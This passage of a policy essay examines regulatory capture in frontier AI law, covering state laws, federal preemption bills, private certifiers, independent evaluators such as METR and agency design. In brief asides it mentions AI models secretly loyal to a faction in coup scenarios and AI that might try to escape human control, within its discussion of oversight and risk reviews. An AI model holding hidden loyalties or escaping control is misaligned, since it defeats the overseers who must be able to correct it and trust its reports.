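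Start-ups can have good reason to prefer a single national law, since complying with fifty state laws could multiply their legal bills. But the ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with national ones. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois place their main duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue, so repealing them would mostly save money for the leading firms. Start-ups would gain more from relief from other state rules, such as those on AI in hiring.

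In December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested every federal preemption effort since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Illinois passed its law despite the order. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that some state laws may still face challenges, but suggests that the three states' similar rules could become a national standard in practice.

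Later proposals in Congress offered federal rules in exchange for blocking state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would block certain state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Developers would have to undergo audits and disclose more about their models. These duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). The shared deadline would make it harder for developers to keep the protection from state laws while escaping the federal duties.

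Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would create one national standard for transparency, audits and reports about catastrophic risks, with different duties for developers of different sizes. One of its sponsors said it would cover only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, called the bill an improvement but said it needed critical changes.

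The FRONTIER Act would apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested this kind of threshold a year earlier, because one based on training compute can miss a capable model. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, was good at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Developers and regulators could also disagree about which computing counts as training, and two states might reach different answers for the same model. The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold suits large developers, but it may have come from researchers with a sensible technical argument.

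A national standard would weaken the rules if it replaced Illinois's audits with something less demanding, and strengthen them if it required equally good audits in states that have none. The bill was still before House committees in September. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mixture of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

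### How the two theories perform

| Measure | Main threshold | Leading developers | Entrants, investors and trade groups | What changed | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models (2024) | Basic duties for all; more above 10²⁵ FLOP | OpenAI opposed high-risk status; most signed the later code, but Meta refused | Mistral sought an exemption; open weights got some relief | The EU added duties missing from the first draft, but milder ones than governments wanted in 2022 | Mixed |
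| EU simplification package (proposed 2025) | More relief for smaller firms | A group including Google and Meta sought a pause | Mistral and others sought a two-year pause | The Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months | Deregulatory capture |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training costs | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic sought changes; Musk in favour | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and many open-weight developers against | Legislators weakened it, then Newsom vetoed it | Deregulatory capture |
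| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue for main duties | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI wanted other standards accepted | Trade groups against; some founders in favour | Legislators dropped audits and cut the maximum fine by 90 per cent | Deregulatory capture |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | $500 million in revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version | Andreessen Horowitz funded attacks on its sponsor | Hochul obtained lower fines and no ban on risky releases | Deregulatory capture |
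| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | $500 million in revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour | TechNet objected to audits | Legislators kept audits but delayed them to 2028 | Neither |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | None | OpenAI and Google wanted preemption; Anthropic against the ban | Andreessen Horowitz wanted preemption | The Senate removed it | Deregulatory attempt that failed |

Most of these cases fit deregulatory capture better than the ladder theory, though they don't prove it. Companies or their trade associations asked for weaker rules and often got them. The best evidence that these requests caused the changes comes from California, where Wiener credited Anthropic with amendments in 2024 and a legislative committee linked the 2025 cuts to opponents' concerns. The evidence is weaker for Newsom's veto and for New York, where legislators could have had several reasons for giving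 way.

In the American laws, the changes to the size thresholds mostly protected entrants, the opposite of what the ladder theory predicts. Anthropic's objection to uniform prices is the clearest exception, though legislators had other reasons to drop that rule from a safety bill. However, these cases cover only safety laws and the positions companies put on record. A company that wanted to burden its rivals might ask for something less visible, such as a technical standard, or ask only in private.

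The table also shows that AI companies often disagreed about regulation, which makes "the industry" a misleading phrase. Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about SB 1047 and the ten-year ban but agreed about Illinois. Meta rejected a European code that Google signed. Mistral wanted less regulation than the European Parliament did but still signed the code. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, yet the two took different positions on New York's law. Size alone doesn't explain these positions, since companies often disagreed with others of similar size and sided with much larger or smaller ones.

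### Capture as an accusation

In his October 2025 essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark compared AI to a real and mysterious creature that people needed to face. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called the company principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Clark said the attack perplexed him because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. Amodei then pointed out that SB 53, which Newsom had just signed, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties.

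Sacks was right that Anthropic had influence. It helped shape SB 1047, supported SB 53 and later claimed some credit for the laws in New York and Illinois. But advocacy groups, including Encode and Economic Security California Action, sponsored both California bills. Anthropic never fully endorsed SB 1047 and had asked legislators to weaken it, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that the company created a regulatory frenzy. SB 53 also seems unlikely to do much damage to start-ups, because of its revenue exemption.

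Anthropic's warnings about AI may still have helped it commercially. A company known for worrying about safety can attract cautious customers, and publicity about dangerous AI also advertises how capable its models are. That would give Anthropic a reason to exaggerate the danger, but it wouldn't make the laws a barrier to entry. Sacks's case would have been stronger if he had named a clause that burdened start-ups and shown that Anthropic had asked for it.

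Accusations of regulatory capture can also be used to prevent regulation. People who distrust big companies are especially receptive to the claim that a safety law is a plot to protect those companies, and they may end up opposing a law that the companies also dislike. The accusation is easy to make, and it is hard to disprove because it concerns a hidden motive.

Those who make this argument have interests at stake. Sacks is a technology investor, and investors in AI start-ups gain if their companies have fewer rules to follow. Chip makers and cloud companies sell more when developers build faster. Leading developers that oppose a bill can save the cost of complying with it, and they can cite small companies' difficulties even when the bill exempts those companies. The Chamber of Commerce, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz may all have been sincere about SB 1047, but each had a stake in the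 outcome.

A better check on a company's motives is whether its position stays the same when its interests change. In 2024, when Anthropic was a much smaller challenger, it resisted detailed rules. By 2026 it was a leader and wanted stricter ones, as one would expect if it were using regulation to hold back smaller rivals. But its models had also become far more dangerous by then, and its 2024 letter to Newsom had predicted that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. Anthropic made that prediction before it led the market, so its later change of position is less suspicious than the timing alone would suggest.

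## Rules that limit capture, and their cost to safety or competition

Nobody can reliably tell what a company's motives are, so an AI law should ideally work even if the companies that support it are insincere. Legislators have many ways to make a law harder to capture, but most of them reduce safety or competition to some degree. How much competition is worth protecting depends partly on whether the world is safer with many frontier developers or with few.

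### Would fewer frontier developers be safer?

Fewer developers would mean fewer places from which a dangerous model could leak. Suppose thieves have a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing any one developer's best model. With five developers and independent risks, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. Each developer would also have fewer rivals to race against, and inspectors could watch each one more closely.

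Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the extreme case, in which Western countries merge all their projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. The merged project would have more money for security and more government help. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. In the example above, merging reduces the risk of theft only if the chance of a theft from the single project stays below 9.6 per cent.

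Critics of the note reply that every extra project adds people who could leak secrets or be spies. That is true if each project is the same size, but a national effort to beat China might employ as many people as several companies do.

A merger would end the race between Western companies. But regulation could slow that race without a merger, and competitors have some reason to expose one another's failures and to publish safety research. A merger could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead and leave time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own chips in response, and politicians who had set up a project to beat China would find it hard to stop.

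Centralising's effect on power is easier to predict. A single project wouldn't have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else would probably have weaker AI. A president could work far more closely with one project than with five. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover if its models were secretly loyal to someone, as in some of the coup scenarios. Forethought calls the overall effect very unclear, but guesses that centralising would do more harm than good because of this concentration of power.

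That guess depends on the judgement that merging would do little to stop people losing control of AI. Someone who thought racing between Western companies was the main danger could accept most of the analysis and reach the opposite conclusion. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against centralised power, concedes that having many developers may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

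A single project could have built-in limits. Many companies might adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law might bar the project from lobbying or buying political advertisements. A stricter version would limit it to the first, most expensive stage of training. Forethought objects that a government could later drop such limits, whereas a company with competitors has to offer good products to survive.

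Regulatory capture is more likely to reduce six serious competitors to two or three than to one, and two can race as hard as six, like Halden and Tarn in the earlier example. The public would lose some outside scrutiny and some choice of supplier, and the race would continue. The safety argument for a single project therefore provides only weak support for rules that just reduce the number of competitors.

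### Rules for large companies

A law can spare most newcomers by covering large companies rather than particular models. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a threshold based on yearly AI spending. They note that American law often regulates financial firms and insurers this way, because risky products in those industries change quickly.

Counting the computation behind a model is hard. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on artificial data that took another 4 × 10²⁵ to generate, falls below a threshold of 10²⁶ if only the training counts and above it if generating the data counts too. Failed runs that a developer restarts, and models that keep learning after release, are similarly hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that companies would use these ambiguities to stay just under the threshold, and that regulators would respond with intrusive, expensive checks that didn't improve safety.

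Companies can also manipulate spending figures, for instance by moving research into an affiliate, so the law would have to treat a corporate group as one company. But accountants have much more practice measuring spending than anyone has defining what counts as training.

Regulating the company also covers dangers that testing a finished model would miss. The law could require a developer to protect its research secrets and watch for insiders sabotaging its safety systems, even when it has no new model to release. This could also help limit concentration of power, since a model a company keeps for itself may be more worrying than one it sells.

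The drawback for safety is that a small company could build something dangerous without having any legal duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task for now is to give the public and the government better evidence about the risks, and new risks will probably appear first at the five to ten American companies that build frontier systems. Rules limited to those companies would still leave a gap when others learn to copy their systems cheaply. California's SB 53 fills a little of that gap by placing lighter duties on smaller developers, which cost a newcomer very little.

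### Private certifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Participation would be voluntary. Developers that met a higher standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

A company that captured one certifier would not control the others, and a certifier with needlessly expensive rules could lose business to a better one. But developers might also choose the least demanding certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and government would oversee the certifiers, so officials would keep some of the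 influence he wants to take from them.

Legal protection could also favour incumbents. Suppose certification costs $2 million a year, and the protection saves Halden $50 million a year in expected lawsuit costs but saves Pico only $500,000. Halden would join and Pico wouldn't, and a hospital comparing the two would see that only Halden had a certificate. Fees that rise with revenue would reduce this advantage. Anthropic's framework would not give companies that comply with it immunity from state-law claims. Withholding immunity is better for victims, but in Ball's scheme it would remove the main reason to volunteer.

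In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory body for AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was flawed. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, reply that FINRA works only because Congress passed the laws it enforces and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

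An industry-run regulator for AI might be both weak and hard on newcomers if no government agency supervised it. If developers had to join it to do business, as most American brokers must join FINRA, the leading companies could help decide what a new competitor had to do to enter the market. They would have much less reason to write rules that would stop their own releases.

### Who pays the evaluator, and who can dismiss it

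Most of these designs need someone to check what developers report about themselves. Amodei's plan for slowing AI development would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and he compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose severe fines. He also doubts that evaluators could stay independent. If Anthropic offers entry-level staff $400,000 and an evaluator at the next desk earns a fifth of that, the evaluator will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If Anthropic matches the salary, the evaluator depends on Anthropic's money. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

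The consulting company Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, is open to this objection. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays for the work directly, though it says that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't yet exist. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

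Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could easily survive without Anthropic's money, since its revenue is about $70 billion a year. But the managers responsible for the contract would have good reason to keep Anthropic happy, and Accenture's programmers might not want to lose the tool.

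METR, the non-profit whose staff began working inside Anthropic in October, has a better claim to independence. It is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. However, it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR's free access would otherwise cost millions of dollars, and some of its funding came through a programme supported by a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can ask METR's staff to leave.

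Gyges is right about the last point, which probably matters most. The indirect funding is weaker evidence, because Gyges doesn't show that any donor tried to influence a finding. METR has also been fairly modest about its role, writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

The arrangements differ in who has power over the evaluator:

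| Arrangement | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Donors, with free model access from developers | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Federal examiners at national banks | Banks, through compulsory fees | Federal law | Congress |
| Anthropic's proposed safeguards, at their strictest | Government or a common industry fund | Federal law | The agency that assigns evaluators |

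The banking industry also funds its examiners, but no bank can choose its examiner or stop paying because it dislikes a report. Anthropic's framework suggests similar protections. Evaluators would have to disclose their funding and conflicts of interest. A common fund could pay them, and they might have to wait out a cooling-off period before taking a job with a developer.

A government agency could also rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Suppose four out of five licensed evaluators would object to a dangerous model. A developer that knew which one wouldn't could hire it every time, but with random assignment it would get that evaluator only one time in five.

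These safeguards would answer much of Karpf's criticism if they were compulsory, but they have drawbacks. A long cooling-off period would discourage people who hope to work for a developer later, and few people have the necessary skills. Random assignment doesn't help much if only two organisations can do the job. A common fund would help competition if contributions rose with revenue, because Pico would pay much less than Halden for the same evaluation. Contributions would have to be compulsory, or the largest contributor could threaten to leave.

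### What METR could publish

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. Anthropic planned to revise the report.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but did neither.

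Six METR employees later began working in Anthropic's offices under new terms. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can still require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's better access mattered because Anthropic's public statement, though accurate, would have misled most readers. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, which METR could read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

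In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public couldn't check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. By contrast, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies in an earlier pilot (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) withheld nothing important to the conclusions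 beyond what the report points out.

These disagreements are evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. They are weaker evidence that METR could stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous, since it accepted the company's overall conclusion in both the October and November reviews. A harder test would be a finding that prevented a major Anthropic release.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions also poses a problem, because keeping research methods secret can both slow a dangerous race and protect a commercial lead. A second evaluator or a government agency could read the full text and judge whether each redaction was necessary. Anthropic's framework would have evaluators publish their opinion of redactions without revealing the confidential details.

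Independent audits also don't help much if nobody knows what a good result looks like. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. If so, publishing evidence that many researchers can debate may be more useful at this stage than issuing a certificate.

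### Courts, listed violations and expiry dates

An agency that can block a model could use that power to punish a company it dislikes or favour one it likes. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to sue for any penalty or ban, and that it could act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. In an emergency, it could impose a temporary order, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

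These limits would protect a newcomer from favouritism but could also protect a reckless developer. Suppose an outside evaluator calls a model safe, and the agency's own scientists then find that it can help someone make a virus. The agency couldn't act on that finding alone. It would have to show one of the listed violations, such as that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time. A large developer could also afford to fight in court for years, while a small one might give in after the first letter.

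A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, and that later leaked, is an example of this trade-off. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that it seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a model, and that it would override significant parts of state law. In June, Anthropic had written that Congress should override state law only with federal rules at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework.

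Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better but defended its overall record. Limits on an agency can be a form of deregulatory capture if they make its powers too hard to use.

Limits in a new AI law would also leave the government's powers under older laws unchanged. Officials used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, and other laws to label the company a supply chain risk. To prevent a repeat, Congress would have to narrow those laws too.

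Expiry dates also protect against capture, because the supporters of a bad rule have to persuade Congress again to keep it. But good rules can lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange warnings about cyberattacks, lapsed in the autumn of 2025 because Congress didn't renew it in time. Congress revived it that November, but only temporarily.

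It would make sense to put short expiry dates on privileges such as antitrust exemptions, because the companies that benefit would then have to make the case for keeping them. A scheduled review would suit duties such as model testing better, because when a duty is about to expire, the companies that dislike it only need Congress to do nothing.

### Public computing, access duties and antitrust

Governments can also help entrants directly. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Renting 10,000 H100 chips for a year at $2.50 per chip per hour would cost about $219 million. Those chips could complete around 12 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in that year, but they would provide only 0.6 per cent of the computing capacity that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

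A cluster of this size would help universities, safety researchers and developers of cheaper models, but it wouldn't create a new competitor to Anthropic. Officials would decide who gets the chips, so they could reward friends or companies with good lobbyists. Publishing the criteria and awarding a share of the time by lottery would reduce that danger. The operator would also need to check what people were training, since cheap computing power can help reckless developers too.

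Access duties would require a company to deal with its competitors on fair terms. They are easiest to justify for cloud companies that also build or invest in AI models, because they might gain by refusing chips to a rival. The law could allow discounts for large orders as long as every customer could get them. But a company will build less if it has to share too much of the benefit with competitors.

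Forcing a developer to sell access to its most capable model is riskier. If a rule had required Anthropic to offer Mythos Preview to every competitor in April 2026, the company couldn't have kept the model from people who might use it for cyberattacks. A safer rule would let developers set security conditions but require them to hold a small security firm to the same conditions as CrowdStrike.

Antitrust law can deal with many of the private barriers without a new AI statute. Authorities can challenge exclusive contracts, mergers, and deals in which a large company hires most of a start-up's staff. But a company generally doesn't break the law by growing large through a better product, so antitrust would leave much of the leaders' advantage in place. That limit is sensible if their size comes from good models, but antitrust also can't do much about concentration caused by the cost of training.

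Antitrust enforcement is also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its dominance of internet search in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. In September 2025 a federal judge ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and restricted its exclusive contracts, including those for its Gemini AI app. A remedy that takes five years can still help later companies, but it would come too late for a start-up that lost its supply of chips in the first year.

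### A new agency, and who might capture it

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect people's data. They argue that the United States has built up "regulatory debt" by applying old laws to technologies they were never meant for. Rules for a few frontier developers would leave out the cloud services, search engines and app stores that AI depends on and that large companies can use to control access to it.

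The proposal is also a response to government by informal pressure. Around the time of the June export order, White House officials reportedly pushed OpenAI to restrict access to a forthcoming model. The government dropped both restrictions within weeks, after private negotiations. A developer without White House contacts would find it harder to negotiate. An agency with published procedures would have to give reasons for its restrictions, and a court could review them.

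The industry could capture the agency, as the airlines may have captured the Civil Aeronautics Board. The agency's staff would deal with the same few developers every day and depend on them for information. A broad mandate might help, because publishers, start-ups and cloud customers would also lobby the agency and would often oppose the developers. But the agency might then overlook a merger in return for a developer's cooperation on safety. In aviation, separate agencies handled safety and competition, which avoided that bargain.

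The government of the day could also capture the agency. In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed a president to remove them only for misconduct or neglect. A president who controlled an AI agency could threaten to block a developer's models unless it dropped restrictions on military use. The government put similar pressure on Anthropic without such an agency, so refusing to create one wouldn't prevent this, but a new agency with weak limits could make it easier.

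Congress could divide oversight so that capturing the system would require influencing several institutions at once. Independent evaluators would test models, the agency would act on their findings, courts would review its decisions, and states would keep their own laws. But each extra step adds delay, which hurts challengers most, so every step would need a deadline and enough staff to meet it. Congress would also have to decide whether a model can be released when an agency misses its deadline. Allowing the release would protect the challenger from further delay but could expose the public to a dangerous model.
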